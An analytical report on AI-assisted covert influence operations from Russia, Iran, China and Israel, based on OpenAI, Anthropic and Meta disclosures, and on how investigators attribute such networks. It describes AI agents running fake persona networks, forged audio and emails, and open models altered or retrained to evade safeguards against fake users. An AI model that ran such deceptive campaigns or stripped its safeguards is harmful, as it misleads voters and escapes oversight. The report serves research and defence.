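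Copying scholarship takes little effort, and a reader who opened a few of the articles would have found competent work. The political content came mainly through the "Burke Sovereignty Index", which claimed to measure how independent each country really is. OpenAI found that the index favoured Russia, but one index report gave the United States the world's highest score, then argued that Donald Trump had given away some of the country's autonomy in Beijing. The high score may have helped the index look impartial.

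The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the articles on five platforms, but not the articles themselves. They also used it to write replies to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute. They told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian, but took less care with the website, where an article on Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the usual nickname for a German coalition of red, yellow and green parties.

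The AI-generated people appeared on Instagram as analysts and journalists speaking to camera, and some claimed to be former government employees. Meta used their videos to illustrate full personas. The operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. Scholars searching those sites could have found the papers alongside real research, though Meta does not report that anyone cited them.

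The network had only about 400 followers on Meta's platforms, despite spending about $6,400 on advertising, some of it in Guatemalan quetzals. The related Telegram channels were much larger, although at least one was an unconvincing imitation of a local outlet. Some of the English on "American Observer" was garbled, such as its promise of "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

The institute rejected the accusation, arguing in a statement that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes that third parties' use of its name or index was no evidence of cooperation or funding. That is a fair point about the social media posts, since anyone can promote an institute, but it does not explain the copied articles or the experts who had never heard of the institute. Brandt adds that nobody signed the statement and that the institute names no founder or leader.

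Meta and OpenAI also differ on how closely the institute is connected to the Russian operators. Meta says the operators created it, while OpenAI left open how the two were related. The evidence that people in Russia promoted the institute is strong, but Meta has not published its basis for concluding that they founded it.

### Dark Clark's research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described a front with real employees. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after "Mia Clark", a persona through which people in Russia appeared to control the Social Research Center in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region and India's relations with countries there.

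The operators used the Clark identity to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research, and thinks the staff did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also discussed wage scales, hiring and firing with ChatGPT, which OpenAI cites as part of its evidence for Russian control, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026, CyberScoop). People who only followed the centre's work would have had little reason to discuss these things.

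It is less clear what the operators got for their money. The operation's main purpose was to damage Ukraine, and research on Indian migrants does not obviously help with that. The research could have given them a harmless reason to contact experts, or a reputation to use later.

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this, so officials evidently thought the claim worth answering, but the denial doesn't show how many people heard the recording or believed it.

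The forgery that spread furthest was an email. In their internal reports, the operators said that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported one such event. After a Polish report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

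OpenAI rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, its first at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating fits Nimmo's definition because a politician amplified the story. But it was only one politician, and the story probably suited their existing views. The news reports may also have been accurate about what happened at the school. The deception was about who had asked for the event, so a reporter who checked only whether it took place would have missed it.

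Two clues suggest that the operators may have belonged to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations. They claimed responsibility for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and earlier reporting had linked that story to Politology. According to Johnson, they also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. But OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, which weakens the first clue. Members of Politology might make such a claim and ask such questions, but so might a competitor trying to impress the same superiors.

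OpenAI did not attribute the operation to Politology or to any Russian agency. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories and its partners reported, based on leaked documents, that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. If Dark Clark belonged to Politology, it would be state-linked. Without that link, the public evidence establishes only that its operators were in Russia.

### The Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog

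Much Russian influence work goes through contractors. In 2022 Meta attributed Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation it tracks, to the Social Design Agency (SDA), an IT and public relations company. The US Department of Justice linked early Doppelganger infrastructure to SDA, to another company called Structura, and to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government.

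Doppelganger puts little effort into personas. On Meta's platforms, its operators try to run large numbers of adverts with a few words on a picture, and Meta says it usually blocks them before anyone sees them. In late January 2026, the adverts stopped for more than a month. They resumed in March with Hungary as a new target, attacking the Tisza party before an election. Meanwhile, SDA and ANO Dialog were building smaller networks with more developed identities.

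One SDA network promoted invented news brands such as "Pulse Media UA" in the European Union and Ukraine. ANO Dialog aimed another network at Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026, supporting the Strong Armenia party and the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan. This network also targeted Armenians in Germany, France and the United States, and included the AI-generated persona "Ani, 25". The persona appealed to Armenians in Germany because it seemed to be one of them, so it needed no institute or academic title.

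ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm, US-Media, ran a third network, which relied on opinion polls for authority. The operators often asked emotionally charged, leading questions, then advertised the answers as statistics. In Moldova they did this under the name of a fictitious research institute. In the United States they placed a favourable article about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, on a site that publishes for payment, and promoted it with adverts. At the same time, they ran surveys asking whether Americans viewed Dmitriev positively. The operators could have used those surveys to check whether the campaign was working, but Meta reports no results.

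Hiring contractors puts distance between a state and the personas it uses, but the contractors leave traces. Doppelganger and one of the ANO Dialog networks outsourced work to the same contractor and used similar redirecting links. Meta also traced a network aimed at France and several African countries to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. The freelancers first advertised patriotic posts with no political content, then added political content once they had an audience.

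| Russian-linked network | Removed by Meta | Followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute (mainly France) | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages, 8 Instagram accounts | About 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram | $6,400 |
| SDA (EU and Ukraine) | 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages, 4 Instagram accounts | About 1,300 on Facebook | Not given |
| ANO Dialog (Armenia and Armenians abroad) | 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 13 Instagram accounts | About 9,600 on Facebook, 10,400 on Instagram | Not given |
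| ANO Dialog and US-Media (Moldova, US, Ukraine, Africa) | 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, 3 Groups, 14 Instagram accounts | About 8,000 on Facebook, 900 on Instagram | Not given |
| Invented news outlets (Hungary) | 6 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages | About 15,200 on Facebook | $1,400 |
| Freelancers (France and Africa) | 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages, 6 Instagram accounts | About 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram | $21,400 |

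The Burke Institute's network had the most detailed personas, including videos of people who do not exist, but the smallest following. That is a poor result for the effort, though it doesn't prove the effort was wasted, since the operators also wanted to reach academics and were more active on Telegram.

### Bogus Bylines

The second operation in OpenAI's October report came from Iran and relied on editors to publish its articles. Its operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries, and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and write emails pitching them to publications. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, but that count includes republished copies, so the operators may have written considerably fewer.

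The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and became more frequent after the war began, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One persona, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. Instagram's account information listed the account as based in Iran, and X showed that the persona's account there connected from West Asia through an Android app. Once the platforms displayed these details, an editor could have seen them by looking at the profiles.

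Hoskins posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without staff approval, so the persona did not have to fool an editor. The articles on the British site Middle East Monitor are better evidence of success. NBC News found at least 21 there by four of the invented writers, according to NPR. The site later removed their author pages and did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

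The invented columnists of 2020 used little AI, but they were published in far more outlets than the Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. AI may instead have improved the quality of the writing. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do so a few years ago.

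OpenAI said the activity looked like an influence campaign run for hire by a commercial operator, which it could not identify. It did not attribute the operation to the Iranian government. The campaign's subject would have suited an Iranian state client, but nobody has published evidence of one.

### Three Iranian propaganda institutions

Anthropic found a closer connection to the Iranian state in a case it calls GTG-34001. It banned three accounts whose users worked within, or on behalf of, official propaganda institutions:

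- **The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO)**, which belongs to Iran's culture ministry. The user produced documents with the ICCO's branding, including a nine-part plan for influence work abroad and detailed arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral.
- **The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi**, which ran a "cognitive warfare command room" from a seminary in Mashhad. Its "Catapult" project used dozens of activists to rewrite the security services' public reports for personas with no apparent link to those services. It then paid to promote the material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.
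- **The Bina Cultural Observatory**, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. Anthropic linked this account to a director-level official, who had Claude write messages in the voice of a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). During the 2026 war, the operation also attributed false claims to the American research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND.

The ICCO user explained such fronts by writing that the job of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". Foreign writers and apparently independent news sources would tell the story, and hashtag campaigns would seem to come from ordinary citizens. The users worked on the material with Claude in six languages and planned for 20.

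The users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. But they repeatedly told Claude where they were, who they worked for and what their jobs were. A user drafting plans for a ministry could lie about an employer but would have little reason to. Institutional footers on the documents, public records of the people involved and, in the Bina case, account data supported these claims.

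This is stronger public evidence than Anthropic gave in the Emirati case, where it did not name the officials or their agency. It still cautiously calls the Iranian accounts "state-aligned", even though it says the people behind them work inside state institutions or on their behalf.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Three after it found the content on several platforms, including channels on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service, that support the IRGC's views. Those channels reached Persian speakers in Iran, and their owners were probably willing to post the content. Anthropic gives much less evidence that the foreign-language material reached readers abroad, although much of the planning was aimed at them.

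### Placed articles and social media posts

Bogus Bylines offers the best comparison between articles and social media posts because the same operators tried both. Besides offering articles to editors, they had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian. The comments received few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny. Across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, OpenAI also finds that those that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

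Part of that pattern comes from the scale, which defines Category Four by media pick-up. An operation that places articles therefore scores higher even if hardly anyone reads them. Antoniuk reported that one of the outlets in the Iranian case had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is its possible audience rather than a count of readers. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, according to Johnson.

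Some fake accounts do attract followers. Meta removed an Iranian network of invented Azerbaijani news brands that had about 23,600 followers on Facebook and 77,200 on Instagram. It also removed another network, whose personas posed as ordinary Americans, that had about 79,400 followers. In both cases, the operators built an audience around their own brands or meme pages. The operators of the Azerbaijani brands also commented on posts by real Azerbaijani news outlets, but Meta does not report how much response the comments drew.

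Readers trust a real outlet and other publications can cite it, which gives an article there an advantage that follower counts do not measure. The forged email in Peru worked in a similar way. It relied on a school that trusted the education authority and reporters who found the event worth covering, and it needed no followers or generated faces. However, successful forgeries are easier to find than failed ones. Nobody can tell how often either method works without knowing how many editors rejected an invented journalist's article, or how many schools ignored the email.

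## Networks run by AI agents: reports on Iran, China and IntelEye

In the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" operation, the operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and draft emails, but they still had to run the accounts and deal with editors themselves. An AI agent could take over much of that work. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that works towards a goal step by step, checking the result of each step before choosing the next, with little human input.

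Suppose an operator wants to reach students in Atlanta. A script can post a prepared message every morning, but it will keep trying to post after the platform blocks the account. A writing tool can produce a hundred versions of the message, but someone has to post them. An AI agent that controls a web browser could open an account, find student groups, write comments that suit each discussion, and produce more of whatever gets replies. If the platform blocked the account, the agent could open another.

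Real systems often mix these methods. The commercial service that Anthropic found in 2025 let Claude choose whether a persona should like, share or comment on a post, but the operator had already decided what each persona believed. When officials or journalists call a network autonomous, they could mean anything from one automated decision to a fully automated campaign.

### Meliorator's "souls" and "thoughts"

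Russian operators automated a large network before such agents were available. Affiliates of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had access to software called Meliorator as early as 2022, according to the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), a joint advisory by American, Dutch and Canadian agencies. The affiliates used it to create personas on X and spread disinformation in and about at least seven countries, including the United States, Poland and Ukraine.

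Users worked from a control panel with a tab for "souls" and a tab for "thoughts". A soul was a false identity. The user chose some of its characteristics, and the software filled in the rest, including location and politics. Thoughts were ready-made actions that one soul or a group could carry out, such as sharing a video or commenting on a post.

Some accounts had a photo and a biography and did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The developers built a third group from data collected by a web crawler, so that these personas showed no sign of AI. They looked the most genuine, and the operators used them to repeat disinformation from other accounts.

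The agencies called Meliorator "AI-enhanced", but it may have used little AI. Its profile photos were AI-generated, while its biographical details came from Faker, a free tool that programmers normally use to fill test databases with invented names and addresses. Meliorator could answer direct messages but generally did not, because a conversation would have required real-time replies. Current language models can hold such conversations, which is probably the biggest practical difference between Meliorator's personas and those run by an AI agent.

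The evidence for who ran Meliorator comes from a criminal investigation. CyberScoop reported that search warrants allege the deputy editor-in-chief of RT had the accounts created. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* adds that in early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation to manage the network, using RT employees. American authorities searched almost a thousand accounts and seized two web domains that the operators had used for the accounts' email addresses, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The Justice Department announced that X had suspended the remaining accounts.

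Investigators also obtained parts of the code. They could tell from it that Meliorator worked only on X as of June 2024 and that its developers probably planned to extend it to Facebook and Instagram. Nobody has published comparable evidence about the agent campaigns of 2026.

### What GoLaxy planned and what it used

The Chinese company GoLaxy had more ambitious plans. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). In 2025 two Vanderbilt University researchers, Goldstein and Benson, released a 399-page archive of the company's leaked files in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Benson told The Record that he was very sceptical when he first saw the material.

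The researchers told the legal affairs site Lawfare that the files describe a "Smart Propaganda System" for collecting millions of pieces of data a day, building psychological profiles of people and generating personas. In principle, such a system could profile a particular person and produce a persona likely to appeal to them. The files also contain photos of Americans.

Goldstein and Benson believe much of this was already in use. In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) republished, they wrote that GoLaxy had deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan and might be preparing to expand into the United States. They described AI-driven propaganda as "operational, sophisticated" and already changing how public opinion can be manipulated.

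In *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg (2026) is more cautious. She notes that researchers found the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage of development and not yet engaged in sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy was experimenting with software that comments, reposts and likes automatically, but fully autonomous systems still seemed to be largely in testing.

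Both accounts can be true if GoLaxy did some work on Hong Kong and Taiwan with simpler tools than the ones it was designing. The documents are better evidence of what the company wanted to build than of what it had running, because a firm seeking government contracts has a reason to describe a trial as a finished product. The photos of Americans show that GoLaxy was interested in them or had collected data about them, but not that it ran a campaign in the United States.

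GoLaxy's relationship with the Chinese state is also uncertain. The company has listed security and military bodies among its clients, according to Ohlberg, but Defense One found no public confirmation that the government controls it directly.

Ohlberg describes the company as part of a large domestic market. In 2016 a central directive required government offices at every level to respond quickly to public criticism online, and thousands of them now buy monitoring services. Some suppliers also sell systems for managing people who post comments. Even officials in small cities increasingly want their suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts.

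Most of these systems still depend on people. The software assigns tasks and talking points to human commenters, then checks whether they have done the work. Chinese firms have trouble finding enough staff who write foreign languages well, so Ohlberg expects language models to be especially useful to them abroad. A writing tool could meet that need without an agent running the whole campaign.

### Americans invented in China

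Two groups of ChatGPT users, both likely in China, worked in roughly this way. OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes how they used the model before the company banned them.

The first group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, much like the suppliers in Ohlberg's study. Its members posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. In one case they asked for comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, based on reporting by a real regional newspaper.

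The operators also invented Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. These personas were supposed to contact a YouTuber and encourage a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about America's "dark side". OpenAI thought the tactic was new. It could have led a real person to criticise the United States to an existing audience, though OpenAI doesn't report that the officer did so.

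The second group produced short comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy. Its members told ChatGPT to draw Donald Trump but leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One member called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. Some requests used the vocabulary of China's police and public security system, but OpenAI could not establish where the users worked.

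The first group came closest to automation. Its members asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it sort usernames and format links for spreadsheets. An internal report on Facebook explained how to build believable "daily life" personas and test which topics and formats worked best. An agent could in theory run those tests and act on the results, but in this group people planned the work and ordered comments in batches. OpenAI does not report whether they got the code working.

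Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response. It rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale, although it writes elsewhere in the report that the first group's material appeared on several platforms.

OpenAI had an interest in this case because it needs data centres and because a network connected to the second group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns about electricity prices, and it found no evidence that they had changed anyone's mind.

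### The New York Times investigation

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported that campaigns from Iran, China and Israel had given AI agents a much larger role. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a summary of the findings from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, operators used freely available Chinese models to build hundreds of agents. The agents then set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages.

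The models were open, so anyone could download and change them. The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing the Times, reports that US officials said developers had altered them so that the agents could evade safeguards against fake users and manipulation.

The claims rest on different kinds of sources:

| Claim | Source behind it |
|---|---|
| Agents handled nearly the whole process of a campaign | US officials and researchers who spoke to the Times |
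| State-backed groups ran the Iranian and Chinese campaigns | US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers |
| Two private companies ran the Israeli campaigns | The same investigators |
| IntelEye gave agents control of social media accounts | IntelEye's co-founder |
| Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts | The Times, with a close match in Meta's August report |

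The first claim matters most here and is among the hardest for outsiders to check. Anadolu's report allows for some human work, since it refers to "nearly the entire process" and calls the campaigns relatively crude. The Israeli news site ynet went further, describing the campaigns as fully autonomous and no longer needing a human operator. But even a very capable agent needs someone to set its goal, provide a computer, and probably pay for accounts or phone numbers.

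The Chinese campaign is the least documented. Anadolu's story gives no subject, target country or number of accounts for it, so readers can't compare it with GoLaxy's plans or with the two groups that OpenAI banned.

The Jerusalem Post also quotes Meta's August report on AI "embedded within automated systems". Meta's example was the Israel-based "Mother-Child" commenting system. Meta also wrote in the same report that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale". The quoted passage therefore supports the Times's findings less than it seems to.

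### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

IntelEye is the only company that has publicly confirmed giving agents control of fake accounts. Former employees of NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, founded the Tel Aviv-based company, which launched in June 2023. One of the founders, Haba, worked at NSO with its former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, according to The Intercept (2024). Unlike BlackCore, IntelEye has an official registration number. The Israel Innovation Authority's undated company listing, *INTELEYE LTD*, shows seven employees and includes governments among the company's intended customers.

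According to The Jerusalem Post, IntelEye built its agents with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents ran about 1,000 fake accounts that joined discussions about Israel's 2026 election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

Maor Sellek, the company's co-founder and chief executive, told the Times that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns". He described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect such misuse. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to increase engagement with posts, without much success.

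Sellek has no obvious reason to say that agents ran the accounts if people did, though a technology company might exaggerate how well its software works. His description is also believable because the company has only seven people, who would struggle to run 1,000 active accounts by hand. The agents did not open the accounts, which IntelEye bought. The company lost about nine in every ten, perhaps because sellers delivered accounts that were already dead or because the platforms blocked them.

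The network's purpose is harder to judge. It posted on both sides of the argument, which is consistent with a test, since a client would normally want to help one side. It could also have been a demonstration for future clients or an attempt to make the debate more hostile. A company that sells online intelligence to governments could use the results for research or product development, and the two can overlap.

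Whatever the network's purpose, real voters could come across comments from fake people during an election campaign. Under Meta's rules, a coordinated network like this would count as inauthentic even if its owner were doing research. A dated test plan, or a warning to the platforms before the experiment began, would help support IntelEye's explanation.

### An Iranian network with 79,400 followers

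A month before the Times report, Meta had described what appears to be the same Iranian campaign. The company removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that people in Iran had used to target the United States. The personas claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians in their posts. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

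Anadolu's summary of the Times describes Iranian accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted memes, tagged journalists and politicians and criticised the Republican Party. They were active in the first half of 2026, the main period that Meta's report covers, and had nearly 80,000 followers. So many details match the Iranian network in Meta's report that the two are very likely the same.

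But the two accounts differ on how much the operation relied on AI. The Times's sources said agents ran almost everything. Meta reported only that "some" of the content was AI-generated, and referred throughout to operators who used the accounts. A spokesperson told Axios (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*) that the AI content included memes. Axios concluded that the tactics were not especially novel.

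One explanation is that Meta could not tell that AI agents were running the accounts, because a platform's records do not always show whether an account was run by a person or a program. Meta told Axios that it had shared information with US law enforcement, and officials may have combined it with intelligence that Meta didn't have. The officials may also have known about related accounts on X and TikTok.

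Alternatively, people may have run the network and used AI mainly to make pictures. Unlike IntelEye's, this network's size is not evidence of automation, because a small team could manage 35 accounts without agents. Agents may also have run the personas while people chose the memes.

The network's 79,400 followers had subscribed to Instagram accounts, including meme accounts whose jokes could attract followers whoever ran them. If people rather than agents chose the successful jokes, the follower count would be evidence that the operators understood their audience, but not much evidence of what agents can do. Meta's spokesperson described the network's reach as "moderate" and the engagement as "meaningful but limited".

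The operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets, proposing to work together on content, but none of these approaches succeeded. If agents wrote the messages, they failed at one of the tasks where conversational ability should have helped most.

Meta's evidence shows that the Iranian network used AI. The claim that agents ran it still depends on officials who have not published their evidence. Records from the agent software, or instructions recovered from the operators' computers, could confirm or refute that claim.

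### Are agents common?

Research on X gives some reason to doubt that agents have spread widely. From 2024 to 2026, Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, tracked accounts that it linked to Russian and Chinese influence work. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, while the number of posts fell by half. Operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns, and the company concluded that they were not widely using agents to open new ones. It suggested that operators might lack the skills to do so, or that X's protections might be strong enough to prevent it.

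If agents had made large networks almost free, the number of accounts should have grown. But the company could count only the accounts it recognised as fake, and it might have missed agents that imitated people well. Its figures also cover neither Iran nor Israel, and an agent could be running a reused account. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the Times that agents can blend in by looking more like human users, and he expected campaigns that use them to become more common.

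### When the AI company cannot see the work

Anthropic and OpenAI could read what the Emirati, Iranian and Russian operators typed because Claude and ChatGPT run on servers that the two companies control or rent. With an open model, the operator downloads the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and runs it on a private computer. The developer receives no copy of the requests and has no account to ban, and no technology company can switch the model off, as ynet pointed out. The operator can also retrain the model not to refuse requests.

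A private file like the "Deadshot" doctrine would then stay on the operator's own machine, as would the job titles that Iranian officials gave Claude and a Russian operator's questions about salaries. Those details helped show who the work was for, which is often harder to establish than whether an account is fake.

Some operators still prefer commercial models. OpenAI found it ironic that the two Chinese groups used an American model to criticise American AI, and could not determine why. OpenAI had earlier reported that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasised running Chinese open models on local computers. Operators who follow that strategy would not appear in OpenAI's reports unless they also used ChatGPT.

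Investigators would still have the platforms' records, and operators may have to buy accounts, rent servers or register domains, which can leave further traces. The American authorities reached Meliorator partly through its domains, without help from an AI company. But investigators would not have the instruction given to the agent, which offers the best chance of telling whether the agent or a person chose the targets.

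## How investigators decide who is behind a network

Even a recovered instruction showing who chose an AI agent's targets would not show who employed that person. Attribution is the reasoned finding of who operated, directed or paid for an operation. It involves several claims that news reports often merge into one:

1. These accounts belong together.
2. This operator runs them.
3. This organisation employs the operator.
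4. This client paid for the work.
5. This state directed it.

Investigators need separate evidence to show that accounts share an operator, who that operator is, who employs the operator, who the customer is, and whether the customer ordered the deception. Two hundred accounts that post the same text in the same minute probably share an operator, but the text does not identify that operator. A login from Moscow may place the operator in Russia without revealing the employer. If investigators find a payslip, they can identify the employer but still need evidence of who the customer is. Even a government that paid for the work may not have ordered the deception. Twitter thought that Smaat, a Saudi marketing firm, had acted for its clients but not necessarily with their knowledge.

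Published attributions vary in precision. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from a NATO-accredited centre and a Ukrainian government centre, distinguishes four levels. The first and least precise identifies only the country where the operators are based. The second connects them to an organisation, such as an army, without showing that they were carrying out government policy. The third adds evidence that the organisation was acting for a state. The fourth also identifies the people who did the work and the authority they worked under.

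Meta often stops at the first level of attribution, with phrases such as "links to individuals in Russia", which do not establish whether those individuals work for a state. Meta traced one network of invented Azerbaijani news brands to Azerbaijani individuals in Iran. They could have been working for the Iranian state, or they could have been emigrants with their own quarrel with Azerbaijan's government.

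### Traces left by accounts and websites

Shared infrastructure is good evidence that websites belong together if few unrelated sites would share it. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, looked for websites the outlets were using to get round the ban. Smith and colleagues report that the institute's analysts counted a site only if it matched at least two technical indicators, such as an internet address and a Google Analytics ID. Requiring two indicators also helps protect against planted clues, since anyone can copy an analytics ID from another site's source code.

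Smith and colleagues are less strict in their own analysis of fondfbr.ru, the website of a foundation set up by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. They treat it as suspicious that the site shared an internet address with about 1,700 others and used free security certificates, renewed about every 90 days, though they accept that none of these details proves coordination by itself. Cheap hosting companies routinely put many customers on one address, and millions of ordinary sites use the same certificates. The foundation's public connection to Prigozhin is much better evidence.

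Timing can reveal links between accounts presented as unconnected, as it did when LKM's sites published near-identical articles within three minutes. But genuine campaigners and newspapers can also publish the same thing at the same time. Working hours are even weaker evidence. A network that posts from nine to six in one time zone could be run from any country in that zone, or its operators could be working shifts elsewhere to match their audience.

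Login and payment records can reveal more, but usually only the platform can see them, and operators can disguise their logins. According to Meta, the Iranian network that posed as Americans used only US and Canadian internet addresses. Payment records are harder to disguise, and Smith and colleagues consider financial evidence some of the strongest available, but it can still mislead. The people promoting the Burke Institute paid for some adverts in Guatemalan quetzals, but that doesn't mean Guatemala was the sponsor. If the payment card is in a marketing firm's name, investigators still have to find out who paid the firm.

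### Documents, statements and human sources

Internal documents can connect an operator to an employer or client in a way that public posts cannot. In September 2026 Anthropic described an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. At least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media. Their files described a committee that approved material, and they repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract". A contract shows that someone agreed terms, but not that the movement's leaders approved each deception. Anthropic thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

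Documents can also be drafts, forgeries or, as some of GoLaxy's leaked files may be, sales pitches.

What operators say about themselves is most useful when they have nothing to gain by lying, as when Iranian officials told Claude where they worked. The "Dark Clark" operators' boasts to a superior are less reliable. Denials need the same scrutiny because a company accused of running fake accounts has a clear reason to blame a former employee.

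Human sources can explain relationships that leave no technical trace. In the Central African Republic, the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of the people in a Russian operation, which let Anthropic check its own records. But an informant may have seen only part of an operation, or may have a grudge or a financial motive. Meta's separate finding mattered because Reuters' documents about BlackCore came from a single unnamed person.

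### Why "who benefits?" is weak evidence

Investigators also ask whose interests an operation serves. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) warns that several countries often share priorities, and that some operators imitate another country's motives to shift the blame. A more ordinary problem is that sincere supporters and hired firms also produce material that suits a government.

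Suppose investigators find 200 networks that post about a Gulf government's rivals. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Who is behind the networks | Networks | Posts match the government's interests | Private files addressed to its officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Firms working for private clients | 60 | 45 | 2 |
| Sincere supporters acting alone | 120 | 90 | 0 |

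Before looking at the content, an investigator would give any one network a 10 per cent chance of belonging to the government. Of the 155 networks whose posts match the government's interests, 20 belong to it, or about 13 per cent. A match therefore raises the probability only slightly, even though every government network has posts that match.

Private files addressed to officials are much more informative. Only 12 networks have them, and 10 of those (about 83 per cent) belong to the government. The other two belong to firms hoping to win government work. Real investigators don't know these proportions, but for them too, a clue is useful only if it is much more common under one explanation than under the others.

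### PRISONBREAK and its rival explanations

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes 53 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The researchers named the network PRISONBREAK. They openly compared rival explanations for who ran it and concluded that it was most likely an Israeli government agency or a contractor working under its close supervision.

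The researchers had high confidence that the network was coordinated and fake, and the evidence that the accounts belonged together is strong. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain. The researchers write that all the accounts dated from 2023, but their list includes one from February 2025. About 99.5 per cent of the posts came after the network became active in January 2025. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site rather than its phone app, and activity rose and fell with a Middle Eastern working day.

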